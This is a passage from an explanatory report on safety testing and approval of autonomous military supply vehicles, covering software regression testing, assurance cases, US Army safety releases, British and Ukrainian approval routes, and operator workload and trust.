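| 1,600 km | 80 | 1 per 20 km | 1 per 40 km |
| 10,000 km (forecast) | 200 | 1 per 50 km | 1 per 100 km |

The current rate is the slope of the curve. It is better than the average, which includes the early, worse software. To reach one intervention per 100 kilometres, the team would need another 8,400 kilometres of testing and fixing at the same pace of improvement. If the programme can fund only 2,000 kilometres, its manager can tell well in advance that it will miss the target.

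The forecast depends on test conditions staying comparable. The Department of Defense warns that most growth models do not account for changes in the environment. Interventions may drop when the team moves from wet grass to a gravel road, even if the software is no better, and may rise when it moves into woods, even if the software has improved. Testers can plot a separate curve for each type of terrain, or mark each move and software version on a single curve.

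A falling intervention rate is also weak evidence about rare fatal failures. Most interventions may involve bushes and ruts, and fixing those problems won't necessarily help the software recognise a man in the grass. The 1,600 kilometres don't count as failure-free distance for the latest version, which may have driven only the last 50.

### What survives a software change

After an update, the team has to decide which old results still apply. It can start with what the changed code does:

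| Changed code | Evidence that mostly survives | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, which recognises people and terrain | Braking distances, tipping angles, radio range | Prone dummies in all approved grass and light; needless stops; reversing towards people |
| Planning, which chooses path and speed | Recognition from recordings at similar speeds and angles; radio range | Simulated trips; stopping gaps; boundaries; slopes and turns |
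| Radio, which carries orders and video | Recognition and driving with a good link | Delay of stop orders; link loss and return; discarding of old orders |

The table applies only if the parts of the software don't disturb one another. If a new video program shares a computer with the braking software and delays it by 0.3 seconds, the vehicle travels another 1.5 metres at full speed before it brakes. The Department of Defense recommends code isolation, which keeps safety-critical software separate from the rest. Changes to the critical part then get thorough testing, and other changes need less. Isolation costs more at the start and requires a modular design, so a programme can't easily add it when the first update is due.

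The team might then choose its repeat tests, which engineers call regression tests, as follows:

1. Trace the change to every function that uses its output, and to the hazards that depend on those functions.
2. Run the old and new versions on all the recordings and simulated trips, and examine every difference.
3. Repeat the field tests for the affected hazards, along with a fixed set that follows every update, such as emergency stops and lost-link behaviour.
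4. Repeat every test that an earlier version failed, because old faults can return.
5. Repeat a few randomly chosen tests that the change should not affect. If the results differ, the trace in step 1 was incomplete.

If the updated version passes 59 repeated runs, the team has evidence for only 95 percent reliability in those conditions, even if the old version passed 2,000. The team can give the old runs partial weight, as with the buggy, only if it can explain why their results are still valid after the change. The officials who issued the safety release decide separately whether it still holds after an update.

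### Why a retrained model is harder to bound

Suppose an engineer lowers the braking threshold from 50 percent to 40 after the near miss with the dummy. The change directly affects only shapes that the software rates between 40 and 50 percent likely to be a person. The engineer can find every such shape in the recordings and see what the vehicle would now do. The extra braking may have side effects, such as stopping the vehicle in a ford, but the team knows where to start looking for them.

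Retraining the recognition network changes millions of parameters, so any picture may get a different rating. The Department of Defense notes in its operational testing manual that repeated training on the same data may produce different models. Engineers therefore can't predict how the ratings will change from the new training pictures alone, and have to measure the change by testing.

An updated network can miss fewer people overall but become worse at detecting some of them. Suppose the old version misses 20 prone dummies in 2,000 recordings and the new one misses 12. The new version may have corrected 15 of the old misses and added 7. If all 7 show a dummy lying with its feet towards the vehicle, the update has created a new blind spot. The manual's methods include differential testing, which treats disagreements between similar programs as signs of a possible fault. Here the two versions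 disagree on 22 recordings, so the team would review those instead of all 2,000. This method can't reveal failures on postures that are missing from the recordings.

A vehicle that keeps learning in the field is even harder to assure, because its software changes without an update. In an example from the Department of Defense, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Such a vehicle might not move on the battalion's dirt track. The department also warns that learning systems can lose their training for rare but important situations, and that test results describe these systems only at the time of the test. For the resupply vehicle, the simplest solution is to switch off learning in the field and send recordings back to the engineers.

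### Updates to vehicles in service

The US Department of Defense manual requires programmes to plan for changes after fielding. The programme manager must set the criteria that trigger new operational testing, and test plans must state when engineers retrain models and which regression tests follow. Testers must also support monitoring of the vehicles in service and the ability to return to an earlier software version if a new one performs badly. Returning to the earlier version restores its known behaviour, and its test evidence applies again, provided the vehicle's hardware and use have not changed.

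These requirements don't show what a unit does when an update arrives. According to the department's own guidebook, current policy doesn't always support continuous testing, and contracts for it can be a problem. Delaying an update to test it can also be dangerous. In Ukraine, if the enemy starts jamming a radio frequency, crews may need new radio code within days, and they keep losing vehicles while it is being tested.

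Suppose the battalion has 20 resupply vehicles and loads a new version on two of them first. If each makes five trips a day, the pair covers 50 kilometres a day and needs 60 days to reach 3,000 kilometres. If updates arrive every month, the pair will never cover that distance on a single version. The battalion could have its engineers combine several changes into one release, except for urgent repairs. It could also limit vehicles running the new version to 2 metres per second where soldiers walk, so that an undiscovered fault is less likely to kill someone.

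## Deciding that soldiers may use the vehicle

The battalion's team now has a hazard log, several hundred test results and a list of conditions it hasn't tested. The official who must decide whether soldiers may use the resupply vehicle can't read all of it, and would struggle to see how a braking test in March relates to the risk of hitting a man lying in the grass in October. The team therefore has to explain how its evidence bears on the decision. All figures for the vehicle are illustrative.

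### An assurance case for the resupply vehicle

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers start with one claim about the whole system, divide it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test, and attach evidence to each. The Department of Defense advises them to write the case while designing the system, so that they can change the design if they can't support a claim.

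For the resupply vehicle, the top claim might be:

> The vehicle is acceptably safe for carrying supplies along the surveyed track, within its operating limits, while a trained operator supervises it.

Four sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The vehicle stops at least 2 metres short of anyone on the track | 299 trials with prone dummies in wet grass at midday, without a miss; braking tests on every approved surface | The sensors detect a soldier as well as they detect a dummy |
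| 2. When the link fails, the vehicle does what soldiers expect | 59 deliberate link failures, each followed by the planned response | Everyone near the track knows that the vehicle may reverse |
| 3. The vehicle stays within its operating limits | Tests of the speed, tilt and boundary checks | Patrols measure the grass and the fords every day |
| 4. Ordinary soldiers can load, supervise and recover it | Two-week trial with an infantry company | Later crews get the same training |

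A commander can check the assumptions. For example, if a new company takes over the position and nobody tells its soldiers that the vehicle may reverse, the second sub-claim fails even though the vehicle hasn't changed.

The Department of Defense also wants the team to look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim may be false despite its evidence. A reviewer finds one for the first sub-claim, because the team tested wet grass on level ground and slopes on dry earth, but never tested a wet slope. At midday, in level wet grass 20 centimetres high, the software recognises a prone dummy from 15 metres on average, and the vehicle needs only 10.75 metres. On a 5-degree wet descent, where the brakes grip far less well, a vehicle at full speed travels 2.5 metres before they act and about 11 while braking. With the 2-metre margin, the software has to recognise the man from 15.5 metres away,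 half a metre more than it manages on average. The vehicle has passed every test, and another 299 trials on level ground would not reveal the problem, but the sub-claim is false because the operating limits allow the vehicle to drive down a wet slope at full speed.

The team could fit better tracks, improve the software or narrow the claim. Narrowing the claim is quickest. At 4 metres per second on the same slope, the vehicle needs 11 metres to stop, including the margin. The team can lower the speed limit on wet descents, rule out steeper ones, and repeat the dummy trials on a wet slope to check the calculation.

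An assurance case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Someone from outside the team should therefore look for the defeaters. The Department of Defense also says that the cases take a lot of work and that overall confidence in them is hard to calculate. Even if each of the four sub-claims independently had a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 81 percent.

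From the repaired case, the team can draft the conditions that a release should impose:

1. The vehicle carries up to 500 kilograms of supplies on the surveyed track. It carries no passengers, casualties or weapons.
2. It runs in daylight, in grass up to 20 centimetres high. Within two hours of sunrise or sunset, when the sun is low, the limit is 10 centimetres.
3. On wet grass it descends slopes of up to 5 degrees, at no more than 4 metres per second.
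4. Before each run, the company confirms by radio that the track is clear. Nobody walks behind the vehicle.
5. The release covers one hardware configuration and one software version.
6. If the vehicle ever fails to stop for a person, the battalion stops using it and reports the failure.

The second condition may be the hardest to keep. Soldiers often prefer to move at dawn and dusk, when drone cameras work less well, but the vehicle's own cameras also work less well then.

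### The US Army's safety release

The US Army decides separately whether soldiers may try a vehicle and whether to issue it to units generally. For a trial, it requires a safety release from its Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC). *Safety Verification*, an older reference page, quotes the Army's definition of the release as a formal document that troops must have before any hands-on training, use or maintenance. The release indicates that typical troops can use the system safely, describes the specific hazards and includes operating limits and precautions. If the unit is to keep the equipment after the trial, ATEC issues a "safety confirmation" instead.

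ATEC's evaluators identify the hazards, verify the safety measures by test or analysis, and determine the residual risk. The official specified by the risk matrix accepts that risk for the Army; the evaluators' signature does not count as acceptance. The unit's commander then uses the release to decide how to run the trial.

In December 2025, *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation* (Sumpter, 2025) described several changes to this process. Sumpter is technical director of the Army Evaluation Center, which writes the releases for ATEC. Each release used to cover one unit at one place until a fixed date, and evaluators generally tried to keep risk as low as possible for peacetime learning. This led to a lot of paperwork as the Army ran more experiments. For three large events, the center wrote more than 34 releases for small drones, their payloads and counter-drone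 equipment, and 19 for other systems, including ground vehicles.

The center now states each risk with and without its safety measures, which is the most useful change for a commander. In the example of the man in the grass, using the hazard log's figures but assuming the operator prevents no accidents, the chance that the vehicle kills someone during its life is 1 in 100, which is a high risk. If clearing the track by radio makes a soldier 20 times less likely to be lying in the path, the chance falls to 1 in 2,000, which is a serious risk. A commander who can't clear the track because a drone is overhead can see that the higher figure applies and decide whether the delivery is worth the risk. Under a flat ban, the commander could only break the rule or leave the company without supplies.

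This also means commanders must make a judgement that the evaluators used to make for them. The lower figure holds only if the soldiers stay off the track, and the commander may know no better than the evaluators how reliably they will do so.

ATEC has also delegated signing authority to the lowest level and now addresses releases to higher headquarters. It has waived the requirement for some releases. According to 45eNord.ca's *L’armée réduit les barrières pour accéder à ses principaux champs de test* (2026), the waiver covers systems that evaluators had already judged low-risk. That is reasonable for a camera or a radio, but a half-ton vehicle that drives itself among soldiers should not qualify.

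A release can now run for longer or have no expiry date, as long as nobody changes the hardware or software. This suits a finished product better than a vehicle still in development. If the battalion's vehicle gets new driving software every month, its release will need a review every month, whatever its expiry date. A vehicle can also become less safe without a change to its design, as its brakes wear, its crews rotate and the enemy learns how it behaves. An expiry date meant that somebody had to review the release even if the design had not changed. A unit that wants an open-ended release could include its own conditions for a review, such as 500 trips or a new operator.

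The Army has put its releases in a searchable database, so units don't have to request a document that already exists. Sumpter still advises safety managers to check with ATEC that they have the latest version for their intended use.

A release for each system can miss hazards that arise between systems. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that soldiers at Fort Bragg tested autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, drone swarms and mine detectors on the same problem at Project Sandhills 2.0. If a swarm's radios interfere with a truck's control link, both systems may still be working as their releases describe, so somebody has to assess the hazards of the whole experiment.

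### No group release for ground vehicles

ATEC has also published "group" releases, which cover many products at once. They apply to unarmed commercial drones in the two lightest military classes, up to 55 pounds, that are on the Pentagon's list of cleared models. A unit can use any of these drones without a new release.

Ground vehicles do not appear to have an equivalent of the group safety releases for small aircraft. *ATEC accelerates safety confirmation for Skyhammer c-UAS* (Harris, 2026) listed ATEC's changes the following June, and the group releases still covered only small aircraft. UGVs continue to get their own documents. In May 2026 Skyborne Technologies (2026) announced a "limited" safety release for CODiAQ, its four-legged robot with a remotely controlled weapon, after ATEC tested it at Aberdeen. The release allows operational testing and "combat evaluations" of an order of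 14 robots. This is the maker's own account, but it shows that soldiers may take a UGV into combat before the Army approves it for general issue.

A group release would be harder to write for UGVs than for small drones. Small drones of similar weight have much the same hazards: rotors, batteries and falling on someone. But two 500-kilogram carriers may brake differently, recognise different things and respond in opposite ways when they lose their links. ATEC could still write a common document for the hazards that UGVs share, such as battery fires and fingers caught in tracks, and cover driving in individual releases.

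In April 2026 ATEC took only five days to issue a safety confirmation for Skyhammer, a British-built counter-drone system. The person who wrote it had nearly 20 years of experience, read the manuals and put questions to the maker, who answered quickly. In June ATEC took part in a further assessment, partly to validate the confirmation. The five days were therefore spent reviewing existing information. Evaluators cannot learn from a manual how well the resupply vehicle's software recognises a man in wet grass, so most of the time for that vehicle goes into producing the information they need.

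### Approval for general issue

Before issuing equipment to units generally, the Army checks that it is safe, suitable and supportable, a process called "materiel release". A safe vehicle can still fail on support, for instance if mechanics lack the parts or manuals to repair it. National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, an older Army filing, lists four kinds of release: full, conditional, training and urgent. A conditional release lets units have equipment that does not yet meet some requirement, with a plan to correct the shortfall. A training release is for training only, and an urgent release meets a pressing need in the field.

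Operational testing supplies much of the evidence for this decision. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires tests of a vehicle representative of those units will receive. Planners must allow time to correct faults found in testing and verify the corrections before the next decision. They must also review whether later hardware or software changes have invalidated previously accepted data.

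The U.S. Army's *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* describes a new policy that replaces the previous process and lets portfolio acquisition executives decide whether to release a system to soldiers. The Army argues that the person accountable for delivering a system should also have the authority to release it. This argument has some merit, because when approval needs many signatures, each office can delay a vehicle and none has to answer for the delay.

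An executive under pressure to deliver now decides whether the vehicle is ready. Under the usual Pentagon rules, the same executive also accepts its serious risks, with the agreement of a users' representative. If that representative and ATEC's evaluators depend on the executive for money or promotion, no one involved in the decision is independent. The Army could reduce this problem with little extra work by requiring the executive to answer each of the evaluators' objections in writing.

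### Approving one task at a time

The Department of Defense suggests certifying an autonomous system for one task first and adding others as evidence accumulates, much as soldiers qualify on one vehicle or weapon after another. A single approval for "resupply" would cover routes and conditions that nobody has tested. Testers break each task into smaller ones, set measures such as accuracy, time and safety, and withhold approval where the system falls short on those measures.

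The battalion's vehicle might progress like this:

| Task | Evidence that carries over | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies on the surveyed track, by day | | The assurance case above |
| The same track at night | Braking; lost-link response | Recognition of people in the dark; what operators can see on their screens |
| A second track | Braking and recognition on similar ground | Survey of slopes, fords and radio coverage |
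| Casualties | Most driving tests | Effects of the ride on a wounded person; a different lost-link response |

The Army is taking a similar approach with commercial self-driving cars and vans at its own bases. At Fort Benning, people drive the vehicles for the first few weeks to map routes that officials have approved in advance, and demonstrations follow in phases (Nieberg, 2026, *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*). Five companies are competing for up to $30 million in prizes. Paved roads on a base are much easier to drive than a battlefield track, but starting with a few known routes makes sense in both places.

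Task approval takes more work than it first appears to, because each task needs its own scenarios and measures, and experts may disagree about whether the vehicle did a complicated task well. Units may also use the vehicle for tasks that haven't been approved. A company with a wounded soldier and an empty supply vehicle will probably put him on it, even if the release doesn't cover casualty evacuation. The team should plan for this by fitting tie-down points and giving the operator a way to switch off the reverse response.

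### The British and Ukrainian routes

The safety case is central in Britain. The Ministry of Defence's standard, Def Stan 00-056, requires contractors to identify hazards, keep a log of them and deliver a safety case for a given use in a given environment. The American standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires a programme to keep a hazard log and get its risks accepted, but not to write an argument that ties all the evidence to one claim. A gap like the wet slope is easier to find in such an argument than in a log that lists braking and recognition separately.

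In Britain, senior officers known as duty holders are personally answerable for risks to life in the activities they oversee. They must show that each remaining risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction was worth. An American official could accept the 1-in-2,000 risk to the man in the grass as it stands, but a British duty holder would also have to explain why the vehicle lacked, say, an inexpensive second thermal camera that would halve the risk.

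JSP 936, the ministry's November 2024 policy on dependable AI, applies in addition to these safety rules. It requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and teams to consider ethical risks as well as safety throughout a system's life. The British documents set out what a team must show but not how long the work should take, which depends on the system and the evidence. A team that began its safety case only after testing would probably take longest, because it would then find that it needed more tests.

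Ukraine's Defence Ministry "codifies" a new vehicle by giving it a stock number, and authorises the armed forces to use it. This wartime authorisation comes before the longer procedure for formally adopting equipment into service, and often replaces it. The ministry shortened the process during the war, but how long it now takes for a UGV is unconfirmed. In its public announcements, the ministry usually describes what a vehicle can carry or how far it can drive, and says little about hazards or residual risk. Units also get vehicles from volunteers and directly from makers, so a vehicle may reach the front before any official has examined it.

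The written specifications in the ministry's recent tenders give buyers a firmer basis for checking vehicles, but a specification for load or range is not a safety case. Ukraine mostly learns about hazards by using the vehicles. This is defensible when the alternative is to send a soldier down the same road on foot, but it means that soldiers may be the first to discover a fault that a week of tests would have found.

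### The dispute over speed

People who want faster approval argue that delay also kills soldiers, although those deaths don't appear in accident reports. A lieutenant in Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps told the Guardian that robots now handle about 90 percent of the army's frontline logistics, according to SOFX, an American military news site. One officer can't know that figure for a whole army, but even a much lower share would spare soldiers thousands of trips under drone attack.

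People who want independent tests argue that a developer rarely finds all of its own faults. The STPA study of an uncrewed aircraft, for example, found dozens of problems that the mandatory safety reviews had missed.

Rough numbers help to show when each side is right. Suppose the battalion is at the front, its 20 vehicles would each make four trips a day, and an independent test would delay them by 30 days. Soldiers would then make those 2,400 trips themselves. If one trip in 1,000 kills a soldier, 2.4 soldiers would die on average because of the delay. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault that the test would find, and that without the test the fault would kill three soldiers before the battalion traced it. The test would save 0.3 lives on average, so the delay would kill eight times as many soldiers as the test would save.

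If the same vehicles were used in a training area at home, where a supply trip by truck kills someone once in a million trips, delaying their use for the test would lead to 0.0024 deaths. The test would prevent 0.1 deaths, about 40 times as many, even if the battalion grounded the vehicles after the first death. The evidence about the vehicles is the same in both places, and only the danger of the trips they replace differs. Ukraine's haste is therefore a poor argument for skipping tests in an army at peace, which has time to test vehicles before it needs them.

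The calculation for the front also overstates the case for fielding the vehicles quickly. It assumes that every vehicle trip replaces a trip by soldiers. If half the deliveries fail and soldiers have to carry the load anyway, the delay leads to only 1.2 deaths. A fault that an enemy could exploit, such as a signal that halts all 20 vehicles at once, could kill far more than three people. The 10 percent is a guess, and only testing can improve it.

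The battalion could also spend the first five of the 30 days testing for faults that could kill, such as failing to stop for a person or reversing into one, then release the vehicle under strict conditions while the other tests continue. Better access to test ranges would shorten queues, which saves time without reducing the evidence. Companies used to have the lowest of five priorities on the Army's ranges, and ATEC's commander, Major General Patrick Gaydon, had to approve their visits himself. He has since delegated that authority for defence work to the test centres, as 45eNord.ca reports.

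In 2025 the Pentagon cut jobs in the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which picks programmes to oversee, monitors their tests and reports on them independently of the services that run them. Since then, the office has monitored only about one in seven of the active programmes on one fast-track route. It is hard to tell whether such limited oversight has let dangerous faults through, partly because an office with fewer staff will also publish fewer of the findings that would reveal them.

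A cheap supply carrier might never have been on that office's list. For most UGVs, ATEC has to provide the independent assessment. Its evaluators now work with delegated signatures and fewer mandatory releases, and they may have only a few days to respond to a request.

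## Supervising vehicles: workload, attention and trust

The assurance case for the resupply vehicle assumes that a trained operator supervises it. The protection this gives soldiers on the track depends on how well the operator, several kilometres away, can see them on a screen, and on how many other vehicles the operator must watch at the same time. As before, all figures for the vehicle are illustrative.

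### What the operator has to know

To step in at the right moment, the operator has to know where the vehicle is, what it has detected, what it will do next and whether the picture is current. Psychologists call this situational awareness. The screen can mislead the operator on every point:

| What the operator needs to know | What the screen can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Where the vehicle is | A marker on the map | Jamming shifts the marker 50 metres |
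| What it has detected | Labels drawn over the video | The software takes a man for grass, so no label appears |
| What it will do next | The planned path and the active lost-link rule | The path changes after the operator looks away |
| Whether the picture is current | The age of the picture, by the vehicle's own clock | Without a clock, a frozen picture looks like a parked vehicle |

Designers most easily overlook the age of the video image, because video on a test bench is always current. A simple safeguard is to turn the screen grey once the image is more than half a second old. If the screen also shows the vehicle's planned path, an operator who sees that it runs through a pond can object before the vehicle gets there.

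### Delay, narrow views and missing motion

If the video arrives half a second late and a steering command takes another half-second to reach the vehicle, the vehicle travels for one second between filming a bend and responding to it, even if the operator reacts instantly. In that time it moves 1.5 metres at 1.5 metres per second, the speed limit near the ends of the track, and 5 metres at full speed. Delay also leads operators to steer too much. When the vehicle doesn't seem to respond to the first command, the operator turns further, and then both corrections take effect. Operators often cope with a long delay safely but slowly, by moving a little, waiting for the picture and moving again.

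A camera with a 60-degree view on the front of the vehicle can't show a soldier who stands 2 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to one side. A 120-degree lens would show him, but it spreads the same pixels over a wider scene. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide, a man lying 50 metres ahead and measuring half a metre across would shrink from about 17 pixels wide to about 6. More cameras avoid this trade-off but give the operator more pictures to watch.

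The operator often has the worst view downwards where it is needed most. Suppose the bottom edge of the camera's view points 15 degrees below the level of the hull. On a 15-degree climb, the steepest the operating limits allow, that edge is horizontal, so at the crest the operator sees only sky and treetops and can't see the far slope until the nose tips over.

A driver in a cab also feels the vehicle lean, shudder or lose its grip. Designers can replace some of this feedback with a tilt gauge or vibrating controls. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), eighteen people monitored a ground vehicle and a drone for hazards, using a visual display, touch signals, or both. They had a higher workload and were less aware of the situation with the drone than with the ground vehicle. The drone demanded more of them and they understood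 the situation less well, although they had about as much attention to give. A soldier supervising a UGV and its lookout drone may therefore find that the drone takes most of the effort.

### How many vehicles one person can run

The usual estimate compares two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle works acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it, including the time to work out what is happening. The number of vehicles one person can run, which engineers call fan-out, is

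N = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If the resupply vehicle drives for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to three others for 20 seconds each while it drives, and so can supervise four vehicles in total. In broken ground the vehicle may need help after only 20 seconds, which leaves time for one other and reduces the total to two.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Vehicles |
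|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed track | 60 s | 20 s | 4 |
| Broken ground | 20 s | 20 s | 2 |
| Surveyed track, with 10 s more to recall what each vehicle was doing | 60 s | 30 s | 3 |
| Broken ground, with the same extra 10 s | 20 s | 30 s | 1 (1.7 rounded down) |
| Teleoperation | None | Continuous | 1 |

These are upper limits. The formula leaves an operator with four vehicles no spare time, and it holds only if each vehicle needs help just as the operator finishes with another. In practice, some requests overlap. If both times vary randomly around the same averages (with exponential distributions), each of the four vehicles waits about 21 seconds on average for the operator's attention, although the operator is idle for a fifth of the time. With two vehicles, the average wait is about 5 seconds.

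Vehicles on the same track also run into trouble for the same reasons. If jamming stops all four at once and each needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention, the operator doesn't get to the last one for a minute. If drones are watching the track, the battalion could lose that vehicle.

The operator may also be in danger. A soldier who spends half the time taking cover, answering the radio or shooting needs 40 seconds for a task that would otherwise take 20. According to the formula, that soldier can supervise two vehicles on the surveyed track but only one in broken ground.

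The most serious difficulty is deciding what "works acceptably" means. A minute without the operator's attention may not harm a delivery, but at full speed the vehicle travels 300 metres in that minute with nobody watching for people in the grass. The hazard log is based on the assumption that the operator prevents half of the accidents that would otherwise happen when the software misses a prone soldier. An operator who divides attention equally among four vehicles watches each one for a quarter of the time, and would prevent at most about one in eight of these accidents. The chance of a fatal accident on one trip therefore rises from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 114,000, with no change to the vehicle. The team should include the number of vehicles per operator in the operating limits.

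### Fort Carson, 2020

The US Army tested crews for armed UGVs at Fort Carson, Colorado, from 15 June to 14 August 2020, two years before the larger trials at Fort Hood. Soldiers in two modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled four robotic vehicles based on the M113, an old personnel carrier. Each robot had a crew of two, one to drive and one to operate its machine gun. Including the crews of the control vehicles, the trial used 12 soldiers for four robots.

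The soldiers could control the robots from up to 2,000 metres away, but not from that far in dense forest, according to Aerotech News. Sergeant Scott Conklin, an operator, said two people could handle the work, but the frenetic pace of using the all-round cameras made it challenging. Sergeant Matthew Morris wanted a better downward view on steep ground to avoid overturning the vehicle. Jeffrey Langhout, head of the Army's ground vehicle centre, said the sensors could not distinguish a small puddle from water 8 feet deep. A second crew member would not have helped with that, because neither crew member had the information.

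*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports how the four robot crews performed in seven live-fire engagements. Two crews earned a qualifying score in all seven, and another did so in six. The least experienced crew qualified in only three because it was slow to identify targets and then to hit them.

Good shooting did not mean that the crews trusted the robots. They rated them on a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral:

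| Rating | Drivers | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Capable of autonomy | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The drivers also rated their trust in the cameras and related displays at about 26 out of 100, while the other crew members' averages ranged from 43 to 52. Even after substantial training, the soldiers did many tasks by hand. Brewer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including technical faults and a cap on the robots' speed in autonomous mode. The gunners rated the self-driving poorly although they had never used it, perhaps because they had picked up the drivers' opinion.

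Only eight soldiers crewed the robots, so the averages are weak evidence about soldiers in general, but they do qualify the praise the trial received at the time. AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster* reported mostly positive reviews from officials and sergeants. The general in charge called the robots' ability to spot enemy positions exceptional, but robots can be good at that even if the soldiers who drive them do not trust them to drive themselves.

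### The Army Research Laboratory's 2026 simulation

A newer study from the same laboratory gives a more hopeful picture. According to Military Times, 13 soldiers in the study, dated 30 September 2026, operated a mixed air and ground formation in a two-week simulation. The formation included a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, one of the Army's planned next-generation aircraft and "launched effects", which are small drones that other vehicles or aircraft release. People controlled the opposing force, so it could adapt.

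The soldiers adapted quickly and developed effective ways of coordinating. Their ratings of their own workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. The researchers concluded that such teams were feasible under the conditions they tested.

Military Times does not give the rating scale, the scores or the number of missions, so the stable workload could have been comfortable or close to the limit. If the harder missions came later in the two weeks, practice may also have hidden some of the added difficulty. People can feel at ease while missing things, so testers also need to check what the soldiers noticed, for example by pausing the screen and asking them where each vehicle is.

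The study does not directly support assigning many vehicles to each soldier, since its 13 soldiers shared two robotic ground vehicles. It also took place in a simulator, without the cold, fear or lack of sleep that soldiers can face in the field. Another study from the laboratory, on reconnaissance, listed trust, communications, shared understanding and mental load as needing more research.

### Other experiments with several robots

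*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) measures how much workload falls when a person gives simpler commands instead of driving. Twenty-four people moved a group of robots either by teleoperation or by "shepherding", in which they used ready-made movements to guide the group via a helper robot. After each trial they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

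The average score on the 21-point scale fell by about 19 percent, from 11.87 with teleoperation to 9.66 with shepherding. The difference is statistically clear but modest for such a large change in how people work. The paper suggests that shepherding may mainly reduce mental demand and effort, while time pressure stays about the same. People still had to watch the shape of the group and decide when to give the next command. An operator who no longer steers the resupply vehicle would still have to watch it.

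A simulation of drone surveillance gives a more direct estimate. According to the summary in *Should we get involved?*, one operator could effectively control up to three robots, and larger groups needed more operators. But the operators were also simulated, so the result depends on the modellers' assumptions about human attention. Like the fan-out formula, the simulation gives a small number, but it is not strong evidence for three in particular.

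A robot can reduce each soldier's workload without improving the team's performance. *When robots reshape teams*, a 2026 paper on search and rescue, notes that a reliable robot can take over simple tasks and free people for harder ones, but that earlier studies consistently found human-robot teams less efficient than all-human teams at processing information, staying aware of the situation and performing the task. An army may still prefer a less efficient team if using a robot keeps a soldier off a mined road.

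### Too little trust, too much trust and slow takeover

Operators should trust a vehicle about as far as it is reliable in current conditions. If they trust it too little, they drive by hand, and the software the battalion paid for goes unused. The Fort Carson drivers' caution may have been sound judgement rather than too little trust, because their robots were early prototypes with known faults. By contrast, the U.S. Army's *research suggests soldiers ai are trusting one another* reports that crew members showed trust and cohesion while working with AI agents in a simulation, run by Army researchers and West Point cadets, of a gunnery team with crewed and uncrewed vehicles. A simulated vehicle is easier to trust because it can't roll over or hit anyone.

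Overtrust is more dangerous than undertrust because it usually goes unnoticed until the software fails. In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, researchers set off a fire alarm in a smoky corridor while a robot pointed towards an exit. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it guide people badly. A stressed operator may likewise accept a vehicle's choice of route because it is a quick answer. In 2003, American soldiers operating a Patriot battery had about a minute to question the computer's output but did not, and the battery shot down a British jet.

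Attention also declines during long periods without a fault. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly 15 percent in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. If the resupply vehicle needs an intervention every 40 kilometres, the operator watches eight 17-minute trips, more than two hours in total, between interventions. Better software would lengthen that wait and give the operator less practice at intervening.

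When something does happen, the operator needs time to take over. In driving simulators, people take a little under three seconds on average to resume control of a car after an alarm, and longer if they are holding a phone. They are already sitting at the wheel and can see the road ahead. For the resupply vehicle's operator, who may be looking at another vehicle, the delays might add up like this:

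| Stage | Time | Distance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches the operator | 0.5 s | 2.5 m |
| The operator turns to the right screen | 3 s | 15 m |
| The operator understands the situation and presses stop | 4 s | 20 m |
| The order reaches the vehicle | 0.5 s | 2.5 m |
| The vehicle brakes on wet grass | 2.5 s | 6.25 m |
| Total | 10.5 s | 46.25 m |

At midday the software recognises a prone dummy in 20-centimetre wet grass from about 15 metres. If the vehicle kept driving while waiting for the operator's instructions, it would hit a person lying there long before the operator responded. The vehicle should therefore stop before requesting instructions, so that a slow takeover delays a delivery instead of injuring someone.

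Testers can measure takeover times by triggering a fault at an unannounced moment during a full-length watch. They should report the slowest responses as well as the average. If most operators press stop within 8 seconds of the fault but one in ten takes 25, a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second travels 125 metres before the slow operators act.

### Comparing the remedies

Alerts save the operator from watching every screen, but they work only if most of them matter. The battalion allows its vehicle one needless stop per kilometre. If each stop sets off an alert, the operator gets up to 40 needless alerts in the eight trips between real interventions, and will soon start dismissing them. Designers can reserve sound for events that need an answer within seconds and show the rest as marks on the map. The software also can't alert the operator to a person it has failed to detect.

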